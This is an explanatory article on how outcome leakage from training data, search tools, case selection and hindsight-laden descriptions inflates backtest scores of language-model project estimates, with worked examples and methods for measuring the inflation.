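# Outcome leakage in backtests of language model plans

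## What a backtest of a plan is, and how the outcome gets into it

In a backtest of a plan, a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to produce text) estimates how long a past project will take, what it will cost or whether it will succeed, as if the project were about to begin. A tester then scores the estimate against the known result. The score measures how well the model forecasts only if no information from after the project's start has reached the model. Outcome leakage is any flow of this later information into the estimate. It can make a model look like a realistic planner when it has only recalled or looked up how the project ended.

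People backtest to avoid waiting for results. The cleanest way to judge a forecaster is to ask about future events and score the answers as the events happen, but that can take months or years, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Some estimates can be checked quickly. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long their own short tasks would take and found that across 68 tasks the estimates were four to seven times too long. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoided past cases by using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so the final sums did not yet exist. But by the time a hospital wing or a payroll system is finished, the model under test will probably be out of use, while archives already hold many projects with known results.

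### The planning fallacy and the methods against it

A tester usually wants to know whether a plan is too optimistic. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite ample experience of earlier overruns. They blamed an "internal approach", in which planners think about the parts of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. A strike, a late delivery or bad weather may each be unlikely, but the chance of at least one such disturbance can be high. With ten independent disturbances at 10% each, it is 65%.

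As a remedy, they proposed an "external approach", which meant asking how long such projects usually last without trying to foresee how this one might go wrong. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote of the planner's "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the external approach is now called the outside view.

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, establishing the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project within it. He retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team continued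 anyway and finished eight years later.

A premortem relies on imagination rather than statistics. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version in which the leader tells a team familiar with the plan that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down reasons for the failure. The project manager then uses the combined list to strengthen the plan.

These methods were meant for people, but a tester can write any of them into a prompt, and a backtest looks like the natural way to find out which one makes a model's estimates less optimistic. The early literature does not settle this question even for people. Kahneman and Tversky warned that their corrective procedures had not yet been systematically evaluated. Klein supports the premortem by citing a finding that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify reasons for outcomes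 by 30%, but this is different from making a schedule more accurate. A tester also cannot assume that models err in the same direction as people, given how far Garikaparthi's models overshot.

### One backtest, from description to score

In an invented example, a county government replaces its old files and databases with a single records system. Work starts on 1 January 2022, and the system goes live 30 months later, on 1 July 2024.

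In October 2026 a tester gathers the documents the county had when work started: the scope, budget, staffing and supplier contract. The tester writes a description from them, gives it to a model and asks it to estimate how many months the work will take, as seen from 1 January 2022. The model may use no information from after this date, which is called the as-of date. Its answer is the plan estimate, and the 30 months the work actually took are the realized outcome.

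Suppose the model would answer 18 months if it used only information from before the as-of date. This is its honest estimate. *Hindcast* (2026), a method for replaying prediction markets, targets the same kind of estimate, the probability that a model would have given at a past moment, before anyone knew the outcome. Once later information may have reached the model, the tester sees only the model's answer and cannot observe the honest estimate directly.

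A convenient score for durations and costs is the log error, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the outcome. An estimate of 18 months for a job that took 30 scores ln(18/30), or about −0.51, where the minus sign marks an underestimate. An estimate of 50 months would score +0.51 because it is off by the same factor, five thirds, even though it misses by 20 months rather than 12. Using ratios also lets a tester average a six-week job with a ten-year one without the longer job dominating the result.

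The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the model gives a 70% chance that the county's system will be live within 24 months, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, because the system was not live by then. A stated chance of 20% would have scored 0.04, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

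Now suppose the model's training text includes an article about the system going live. The model then estimates 28 months, and the log error shrinks from −0.51 to −0.07. Its apparent realism, meaning how close its estimates come to outcomes for whatever reason, has improved a great deal, but its ability to plan has not changed.

Whether this can happen depends on the order of a few dates. One is the training cutoff. A model's training data is said to contain no text from after this date.

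| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2022 | As-of date; work on the records system starts |
| March 2023 | A local newspaper reports that the supplier is six months behind |
| 1 July 2024 | Project end; the system goes live after 30 months |
| January 2025 | Training cutoff of the model |
| October 2026 | Test date |

The model may have been trained on anything written between January 2022 and January 2025. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls text from this interval "bridge" data, because it connects the as-of date to the cutoff. If the cutoff were June 2023 instead, the model could not have learned the go-live date, but it could still have seen the newspaper's report of delay. If the cutoff were December 2021, the training text would contain nothing from after the start, but the tester would be examining a model whose information was almost five years out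 of date.

Zhang and Stadie distinguish answer leakage, in which a model has memorized the outcome itself, from evidence leakage, in which it has absorbed later information that merely correlates with the outcome. The go-live date in an article from July 2024 is the answer, while the delay reported in the March 2023 article is evidence, because a project six months behind schedule at that point is unlikely to be live by July 2023, the date an 18-month estimate implies. Evidence leakage is harder to detect in a test. A model that cannot state when the system went live may still estimate 25 months rather than 18, and may cite only the usual risks of moving old records in its explanation. Leaked evidence can also be misleading, as an overly optimistic press release from the middle of 2022 would be, and it then makes the estimate worse.

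Zhang and Stadie count a forecasting question as clean if it resolves after the model's cutoff. This does little harm when a question opens and closes within weeks. But a 30-month project can produce many progress reports between the as-of date and the cutoff, so for plans it is safer to count interim evidence as leakage even when the project ends after the cutoff.

### Four routes for later information

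The most familiar route is through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model retains of its training text. An article in the trade press about the county's new system is enough to leak the outcome. The test question need not appear in the training text because, as Zhang and Stadie explain, the same later events produce both the outcome and the writing about it. This leakage also grows with time, because an outcome that comes after the training cutoffs of this year's models can be in the training text of next year's, which is one of the problems that led to *Hindcast*.

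Search tools can also leak the outcome, even to a model with an early cutoff, because the web on the test date contains the result. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives the example of a model that enters the harmless query "Google stock price analysis" and receives an article stating the outcome it was supposed to predict. A search for the county's supplier could as easily return the announcement that the system is live. Restricting results by date helps, but *ForecastGym* (2026) found that filtered searches still leaked with every search provider it tested.

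The selection of cases can also leak information, even before the model reads about the project. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A forecaster who realizes that the test is taking place in 2025, with the answer already settled, can rule out "yes", because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. Similarly, a tester who needs a project's actual duration can use only projects that finished. A model that recognizes the exercise as a test held in October 2026 can therefore infer that the county's system went live within 57 months, which nobody could have known in January 2022. Even knowing that the system went live at all is informative, since about 40% of the comparable teams in the curriculum story never finished.

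The last way the outcome can get in is through the description of the project. Someone who writes up a project after it has ended tends to mention what turned out to matter. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on biased news writing, defines hindsight bias in a text as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand, and lists selective citation of early warnings among its signs. A description of the records system might include the sentence "The supplier had little experience of moving old records." That could have been true on 1 January 2022, but the writer could have chosen it from many other true sentences because moving the old records caused the delay.

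Later edits to a genuine early document can also add information about the outcome. *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) presents more than 500,000 software issues (recorded tasks and bug reports) from 44 projects, and flags every issue whose title or description changed after the developers made their first estimate. Even a correctly dated document can leak the outcome. According to *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), a note in a hospital record may reflect a decision before anyone has formally carried it out.

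It is better to use a description of the plan that someone fixed in advance for another purpose. *SAE-Audit* (2026) does this for clinical trials. Its input is the protocol as registered before the trial began, and one of its tasks is to predict whether the trial will run longer than the median of about a year and a half. Few building or software projects leave such a clean record.

### A retrospective test from 2024

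Researchers have already tested how well language models predict the hours of work that past projects took. Carpenter, Wu and Eisty (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the ISBSG dataset, an industry collection of 7,518 software projects. They turned each record into a short description with up to ten features, such as the programming language, the developers' experience and the type of application. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples) to complete these descriptions with the hours each project had taken. They tested it on a held-back part of ISBSG and on two much smaller datasets from the 1980s, Desharnais and COCOMO.

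The results were mixed. On ISBSG the model missed by 2,398 hours on average, which was better than four of the five machine learning methods and slightly worse than the best, which missed by 2,311. On COCOMO its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 537, less than half that of the best of three simpler methods. On Desharnais it did worse than one of those three, which estimates a project from the most similar ones in the data.

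This was a test against realized outcomes, long after the fact, but it had no as-of date, and Carpenter and colleagues did not address leakage. Their limitations section discusses the fine-tuning budget and the age of their edition of ISBSG. They treat Desharnais and COCOMO as unseen data, which is correct for their own fine-tuning, but GPT-3.5 may have seen both datasets in its original training, since they had been in circulation for decades. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of 83 software engineering benchmarks, found that public test material does end up in training text, in one case because a copy was on GitHub. If the model had retained some of the COCOMO records, we would expect its strong score on that dataset. But it lost to a simple method on Desharnais, which is just as old and public, so the scores do not show whether leakage occurred.

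The descriptions may also contain information about the outcome. The sample prompt that Carpenter and colleagues print includes a "Max Team Size" of four, but a project's largest team size isn't certain until the project ends. If the field records the final figure, it may reflect delays, since a manager may add staff when a project runs late. Carpenter and colleagues chose their features partly because they are common early in a project and partly because they correlate with cost, and the second criterion favours any field that the outcome has helped to shape. Their error measures also ignore direction, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the model's estimates were optimistic.

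Papers at the time often did not mention leakage. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reviewed 177 papers on language models in software engineering and found that only 58 discussed contamination of the test data, although the number rose between 2023 and 2025.

Some later work on software estimates tests models against developers' estimates rather than outcomes. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well models predict story points, the relative units in which developers rate the effort a task will need, for 16 real projects. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) uses 23 projects and reports that its data could not show which tasks had gone as estimated. A model that predicted every story point exactly would have matched the developers' expectations, including any optimism in them.

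## How remembered outcomes make estimates look realistic

In the records-system example, an article about the system going live moved the model's estimate from 18 months to 28, close to the outcome of 30. Leaked knowledge can thus be one of several influences on an estimate. Zhang and Stadie describe the strength of that influence with a number, the extraction weight w, which is 0 if the leaked knowledge has no effect and 1 if the model gives the outcome as its answer.

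### The convex-pull model

Their model, which they call convex pull, treats the stated probability as a blend of two others. If H is the honest probability and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the model under test states

P = (1 − w)·H + w·Y

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y), so leakage shrinks the error by the factor 1 − w. The Brier score therefore falls from b₀ = (H − Y)², the honest score, to (1 − w)²·b₀, and the improvement is

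b₀ − (1 − w)²·b₀ = b₀·w(2 − w)

This is the inflation on one question. The first factor measures how wrong the forecast was without leakage, and the second measures how far leakage corrected it.

The estimate of a 70% chance that the county's system would be live within 24 months scored 0.49. With w = 0.5, the estimate would have been 35% and the score about 0.12. The model would have used only half of what leaked but gained 75% of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would have brought, because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. Moving from 70% to 35% lowers the score by 0.37, while moving from 35% to zero lowers it by only another 0.12. Even w = 0.3 produces 51% of the full inflation, so a model that could never recite the outcome may still have a badly distorted score.

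Partial knowledge has this outsized effect because the errors are squared. If a tester averages absolute errors instead, w = 0.5 removes only half the error. Zhang and Stadie make a similar point about programming tests, where the score is the share of problems solved. The inflation in that case is w(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance of solving a problem without leakage, so halving w halves the inflation.

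They also suggest treating w as the product of three factors: whether the model absorbed the fact in training, whether it uses the fact when it answers, and whether the fact is the outcome itself or only evidence about it. They offer this as an interpretation, since scores alone cannot separate the three. The second may well differ between prompts, which matters when comparing them. Values of w near 1 are plausible for well-documented figures. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models recalled exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoffs. They add that any memorization a tester detects is only a lower bound on what the model has encoded.

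For a single question, the convex-pull model assumes only that leakage moves the forecast toward the outcome, since any value between the leak-free forecast and the outcome fits the model for some w. The model becomes testable if we assume that w is about the same across many questions.

### From probabilities to durations

Zhang and Stadie's formula covers probabilities of events that either happen or do not. Extending it to durations and costs is an extrapolation, which their experiments do not test. The natural way to do it is to blend logarithms, because the log error measures misses as ratios:

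ln(estimate) = (1 − w)·ln(honest estimate) + w·ln(outcome)

The log error then shrinks by the factor 1 − w, just as the error in a probability does, and the squared log error falls by the share w(2 − w). For the records system, with an honest estimate of 18 months and an outcome of 30, the blend gives these results:

| Extraction weight | Estimate in months | Shortfall against 30 months | Fall in squared log error |
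|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 37% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 21 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 30 | 0% | 100% |

An estimate of 23 months is still clearly too short, but it removes three quarters of the squared error. The estimate of 28 months from the earlier example corresponds to a w of about 0.86 and removes 98% of it.

Leakage also lowers estimates that are too high. With w = 0.5, a model that would have given a too cautious estimate of 50 months without leakage gives about 39 instead. Leakage therefore makes both optimistic and pessimistic models look realistic, and a tester cannot rule it out just because the estimates went down.

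There is some evidence that language models remember numbers with varying degrees of accuracy. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on past values of American economic statistics. The model recalled quarterly unemployment and consumer prices fairly accurately back to the Second World War. Its answers for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which is more volatile, followed the broad business cycle but missed many quarterly swings. A model with a similarly imprecise memory of a building project might recall that the project ran very late but not the month the building opened.

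### Planted outcomes in twin models

Only its developer can retrain a commercial model without the articles that leaked outcomes, so Zhang and Stadie created a leak on purpose in an open model. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base further on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text. They mixed in news-style documents about real forecasting questions from prediction markets and similar sites, all settled before April 2026. One copy, the treatment twin, was trained on documents that stated the outcomes, while the control twin was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed.

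Both twins therefore learned about the same topics, but only the treatment twin learned the outcomes. A second language model checked that it could answer the question from the treatment version of the documents but not from the control version. Zhang and Stadie dropped the questions that the original model already answered correctly with confidence, which left 988. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. The inflation is the control twin's Brier score minus the treatment twin's.

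With no documents about a question, the difference was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. The improvement was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four. At this highest dose, the treatment twin's probabilities moved towards the outcome by an average of 14 percentage points. The control twin also improved on the original model, by 0.036, from documents about the topics. In this design that gain is legitimate recency, and it is larger than the average inflation of 0.024 over all 988 questions. This suggests that legitimate gains and inflation could easily be confused in an ordinary backtest.

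The twins learned their documents in a short extra round of training, which may differ from how models learn from text during their initial training. Zhang and Stadie therefore also reanalysed published results from Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions deliberately inserted into the training data. In the larger model, one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 and 256 copies by 40. In the smaller model, the effect was large only when the questions appeared many times.

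The convex-pull formula also predicts which questions should show the most inflation. If w is about the same for all of them, the gain should grow in proportion to the honest error. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into fifths by the control twin's error and found that, with 64 documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest, a factor of 13. The formula's prediction was within the margin of error for three of the five groups with 64 documents and four of the five with 16. It was furthest off in the hardest fifth, where it predicted too large a gain.

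They then repeated the exercise with thirds instead of fifths, and sorted the questions in a second way, by how uncertain human forecasters had been before the outcome was known. These are the results with 64 documents:

| Third of the questions | By honest error: measured gain | By honest error: predicted | By earlier uncertainty: measured gain | By earlier uncertainty: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
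| Easiest | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Hardest | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.127 |

The gain rises steeply only in the first sorting and is roughly flat in the second. Zhang and Stadie acknowledge that the first sorting can exaggerate the treatment twin's advantage on questions where the control twin did badly, because it picks out those questions after the fact. The experiment thus supports the claim that leakage helps most where the control twin's forecast turned out to be wrong, but not the claim that it helps most on questions that looked uncertain beforehand.

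Zhang and Stadie attribute the overshoot to a weaker pull on hard questions. From the measured gains, they estimate that w is about 0.5 for the easiest three fifths of questions and only 0.16 for the hardest. A plausible reason is that a few documents do little to change the answer of a model that is confidently wrong.

A constant w also fits the doses poorly. The w fitted to all questions together rose from 0.24 with one document to 0.42 with 64. Under the formula, that increase should have raised the inflation by a little over half, but the measured inflation grew about sixfold. I therefore trust the direction of the results more than the formula's exact numbers, and neither has been tested on project durations yet.

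### Which overruns leakage flatters most

Leakage inflates a backtest score only when both factors of the formula are present. The outcome must differ from what the model would have expected without knowing it, and the model must have learned the outcome in training. Remembering that a famous project finished on schedule would improve an estimate little, and the training text may not mention an obscure project that ran three years late. Inflation should be greatest for overruns that surprised people and that many people then wrote about.

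Coverage matters because models are more likely to recall a fact correctly the more often it appears in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this pattern in the open model OLMo, where it emerged early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose by about 318% the next day, a surprising jump that received heavy press coverage. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". A backtest of this model on the original Kodak headline may therefore measure its memory of the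 outcome rather than its ability to forecast.

Gao and colleagues also looked for the effect across many companies. The link between the model's reading of a headline and the next day's return was about 32% stronger when the model's recall was one standard deviation stronger. For forecasts of companies' investment spending, the corresponding increase was 12%. Both effects were no longer statistically significant for dates after the training cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause.

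If the formula also holds for projects, which is again an inference, a few well-known overruns can dominate a backtest. Suppose that, without leakage, a model's estimates would be 10% too short for eight projects and 40% too short for two notorious overruns. If leakage affects only those two, with w = 0.5, the average squared log error over all ten projects falls by 64%, although eight of the estimates are unchanged. Reporting that leakage affected 20% of the cases would badly understate the damage. Testers may also be more likely to choose notorious overruns, because they can write descriptions from the audits, inquiries and long newspaper reports that followed.

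Evidence from economic forecasting suggests some caution in assuming that remembered outcomes strongly affect the final estimate. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared modern models with models trained only on text from before fixed dates. Given just a date, six of seven modern models were better than the date-limited models at saying whether American growth had exceeded 2%. When the models read central bank documents to help forecast growth, those that could have known the outcome had an advantage of only a few percent of the forecast error. With 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only an advantage of about 9% or more.

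This result could mean that the memory was harmless or that the sample was too small to show harm. The set-up also differs from a plan estimate because the models supplied only one input to a statistical forecast. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) asked ChatGPT for forecasts directly. Its inflation forecasts for simulated past dates matched existing benchmarks, while its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. Leakage would produce such a gap, but the real-time period may also have been harder to forecast.

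### When memory misleads

The convex-pull model leaves out leaked knowledge that moves an estimate away from the outcome, which would require a negative w in the formula. Zhang and Stadie list this omission as a limitation. It could matter a good deal for projects, because much of the writing about a project appears before it is finished and repeats its promoters' expectations.

Suppose the county had promised to go live after 12 months and repeated the promise in press releases throughout 2022, while a single short article recorded the actual date. A model trained on these sources might remember the promise better than the result. If its estimate dropped from 18 months to 15, w would be about −0.36 and the squared log error would rise by 84%. Because the error is squared, an equally strong pull towards the outcome would have reduced it by only 59%.

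Training text may repeat announced schedules often enough to have this effect, but this is a hypothesis without direct evidence from projects. The closest parallel is again in economic statistics. Government agencies publish a first figure for GDP growth and revise it later. Crane and colleagues found that the model mixed the two figures when recalling them, whether they asked for the first or the final one. A model could mix a project's planned and actual completion dates in the same way.

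Old information survives in training text because new collections of web pages contain a good deal of older material, and imperfect removal of duplicates lets near-copies through (*Dated Data*, 2024). *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that all eight models it tested had memorized outdated medical information. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on conflicting texts tend to favour formal texts and those that look consistent with the majority. Official announcements are formal, and while a project is under way they may well make up most of the text about it.

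Other evidence suggests that models may favor actual dates over planned ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current and superseded medical guidelines, and their accuracy on the old versions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, but warns that a common measure of this preference overstates it. Neither finding applies directly to plans. Doctors keep citing a new guideline for years, whereas the opening of a county records system may be in the news for only a day. A planned date and an actual date also don't contradict each other, so a model could remember both correctly and still give too much weight to the plan.

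Leaked schedule revisions can also make an optimistic model look more accurate and a realistic one less accurate. If the county announced in 2023 that the system would take 24 months, a model that would otherwise have estimated 18 months would move up towards 24, which is closer to the actual outcome of 30. A model that would otherwise have estimated 28 months would move down towards 24, further from the outcome.

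Leaked outcomes can also worsen a model's answers to unrelated questions. In the twin experiment, 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the treatment twin became more inclined to answer "no" on all questions, by nearly 10 percentage points even on those it had read nothing about. This worsened its Brier score by 0.028 on later questions, where "yes" was more common. A model that has read about many late projects might likewise lengthen all its estimates. General knowledge of a named company can also distract a model. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a trading test in which hiding company names improved the results.

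Helpful and misleading memories can offset each other within one backtest. Methods that estimate inflation from scores measure only the net effect, which can be near zero even when individual estimates are heavily distorted.

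## Measuring how much leakage inflates a backtest

Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether a backtest is contaminated. Testers read clearly higher scores on the older cases as a sign of contamination, because a model that has memorized outcomes should do better on them, and they read similar scores as a sign that the backtest is clean.

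### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Zhang and Stadie ran this check on questions where leakage should have been impossible. They tested five leading models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3) on market questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, which left 332 to 767 questions per model. They split these questions at the median date and compared the earlier half with the later half. To allow for differences in difficulty, they scored each model by how much its Brier score improved on that of the crowd forecast recorded before the outcome was known.

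Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The usual check would therefore have flagged those four for memorizing outcomes, even though the outcomes occurred after their training data ended.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to recency. A model has read most about the world as it was near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse as questions move further past that date, even if it has never seen an answer. MiniMax-M3, the one model that passed, had the latest cutoff and so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

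They also take this result as evidence that the documented cutoffs are correct, but this inference is less convincing. If a developer had trained on text from a few months past the stated date, the extra text would have helped mainly on the earliest questions, most of which the common period excludes.

Equal scores before and after the model's training cutoff don't rule out leakage. The older cases may have been harder for the model, and leakage may have raised its scores on them to match the newer ones.

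Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the scores alone can determine how much leakage inflates a backtest. Their theorem assumes only that leakage does not raise the average error before the cutoff and has no effect after it. Suppose a model's average Brier score on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15. Nobody observes how the model would have scored without leakage, so that average could be anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score. The inflation could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.85, and every value in that range fits the same forecasts and outcomes equally well. More questions would give a more precise estimate of the observed average but would not help determine how much leakage lowered it.

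The range is so wide because the theorem allows legitimate recency to take any shape. To narrow it, a tester needs something from outside the backtest, such as a known cutoff date or a second model.

### A jump in error at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity, a standard method in economics, relies on the cutoff date. A model's knowledge should go stale gradually, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff. The tester plots the error on each case against the time between its outcome and the cutoff, fits one curve to each side, and measures the step between them:

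J = error just after the cutoff − error just before the cutoff

If the fitted error is 0.16 just before the cutoff and 0.21 just after it, J is 0.05. The main assumption is continuity, meaning the two curves would have met at the cutoff if nothing had leaked. If this assumption holds, J equals the inflation for outcomes just before the cutoff.

This measurement doesn't cover older outcomes, which people have had more time to write about. To cover them, the tester would have to project the leakage-free error back from the cases after the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie found that their data from programming tests did not support such a projection.

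The step can also be too small. Text about an outcome from the last weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data yet, and an outcome from the first weeks after it may have been nearly settled beforehand. This is a serious weakness for project plans. A model with a cutoff two weeks before the county's system went live could have been trained on two and a half years of progress reports, so its estimate would hardly differ from that of a model with a cutoff two weeks after. The step could be almost zero even though both estimates were heavily contaminated.

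A wrong cutoff date also interferes with the measurement. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the main training text of the open model OLMo-2 for documents from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The latest they found was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the documented cutoff. A tester looking for a step at the documented cutoff would have compared two sets of Federal Reserve documents that were both missing from that text.

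The step can also overstate the inflation. In Zhang and Stadie's twin experiment, the treatment twin had a step of 0.052, about twice the average inflation of 0.024. Part of the excess came from the treatment twin's shift towards answering "no", and part from a step of 0.012 that also appeared in the control twin, which had no leaked outcomes. A step is therefore better evidence of contamination than of how much contamination inflates the score.

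### A clean model for comparison

Difference-in-differences uses a control, a second model that has seen none of the outcomes. The tester works out how much each model's error rises from the period before the target model's cutoff to the period after it, using the same mix of questions throughout:

inflation = rise in the target's error − rise in the control's error

Suppose the target's Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.22 and the control's from 0.20 to 0.24. The increases are 0.07 and 0.04, so the estimated inflation is 0.03. The control can be a worse forecaster than the target, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the estimate requires that, without leakage, both scores would change by the same amount between the two periods.

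The tester can correct the backtest by adding this estimate of the inflation to the measured error, which here gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. If higher scores are better, as with the share of correct answers, the tester subtracts the inflation instead. The correction is valid only if the estimate covers all the cases from before the cutoff. A step at the cutoff measures the inflation only near the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie limit their claims about deployed models to that boundary.

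The result depends heavily on the choice of control. A weak model may know little about any period, so its error barely rises, and the method then counts the target's legitimate benefit from more recent knowledge as leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target. The estimated inflation was 0.020 against GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar performance on clean questions, and 0.055 against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. A control whose performance declines faster than the target's hides leakage instead.

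We can check whether two models are well matched by seeing if their performance diverges over a period with no leakage for either. GPT-5 failed this check against Qwen3.5, but the same divergence around the boundary would have made leakage look larger than it was.

A suitable control model will be hard to find for plans. If interim reports count as leakage, the control for a project that started in January 2022 would need a training cutoff no later than that month, and a model that old is probably weak.

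### Results for deployed models

Zhang and Stadie looked for steps in the scores of four deployed models at their documented cutoffs, after subtracting the scores of two controls, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the table, a positive step means the model did better before its cutoff, as it would if outcomes had leaked. The power floor, 2.8 times the standard error, is the smallest true effect that the test would detect about 80% of the time.

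| Model | Documented cutoff | Step at the cutoff | Power floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the steps is significant, but this rules out little, because even the lowest floor is about as large as the treatment twin's step.

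They also applied difference-in-differences to five models, with GPT-5 as the control and July 2025 as the boundary. All five did better on the 265 questions from before the boundary than on the 1,207 from after it, but only MiniMax-M3's gap, 0.039, was significant. Once they subtracted the control's change, that gap fell to zero and no model had a significantly positive estimate. The floors ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. For Qwen3.5, the main target, the developer gives the cutoff only as 2026, so its training text may cover outcomes on both sides of the boundary, and the test would not detect leakage if the model had memorized both periods equally well.

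The approach can detect strong contamination. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by contest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed a step of about 9 percentage points in the share of problems solved at their own cutoffs, and no significant step at the other dates tested. But when Zhang and Stadie extended the test to newer models, GPT-5 showed a step of 12 points in the wrong direction, because the controls had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. Leakage cannot explain that result, so the assumption that GPT-5 and the controls would change equally without leakage had failed.

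The only positive finding among the forecasting tests was for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps an archive of forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's retrospective forecasts with archived forecasts from the earlier OpenAI models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. They found a step of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The step was 0.108 when they used only archived forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead, to balance the forecasting horizons on the two sides of the cutoff.

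This is much larger than the 0.034 in the table for the same model and date. A likely reason is that the controls behind the table had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorized many of the same outcomes. If so, subtracting their scores also removed some of GPT-5.5's leakage. The finding rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and comparisons at dates without a cutoff produced steps of up to 0.048, not far below the bottom of the interval. Zhang and Stadie call the finding a leakage signature at the boundary. It is probably the best evidence so far that leakage affects a deployed model's forecasting scores, but it does not provide a correction for a GPT-5.5 backtest.

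### Probing memory directly

Instead of inferring leakage from scores, a tester can ask the model what it remembers. Gao and colleagues did so when they asked Llama-3.3-70B about Kodak's share price, and they turn the same kind of question into a measure called Lookahead Propensity. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they read off the probabilities that it assigns to these answers before it produces one:

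Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means it abstains. A confident wrong answer therefore counts as recall as much as a confident right one. To check that the commitment reflects knowledge, Gao and colleagues tested whether the direction of the answer predicted actual returns. It did in the half of cases with higher propensity, but they detected no relationship in the other half.

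Llama-3.3-70B put almost all its probability on "unknown" in 42% of cases from before its cutoff, and had a propensity of at least 0.95 in 23%. In 7,806 queries about 2024, after the cutoff, the propensity never reached 0.0001. The model rarely chose an answer when asked whether a company's investment spending had risen or fallen in a given quarter, with a propensity above 0.5 in 2.1% of cases. Most project durations are probably more like investment spending than share prices in this respect, because few people write about them.

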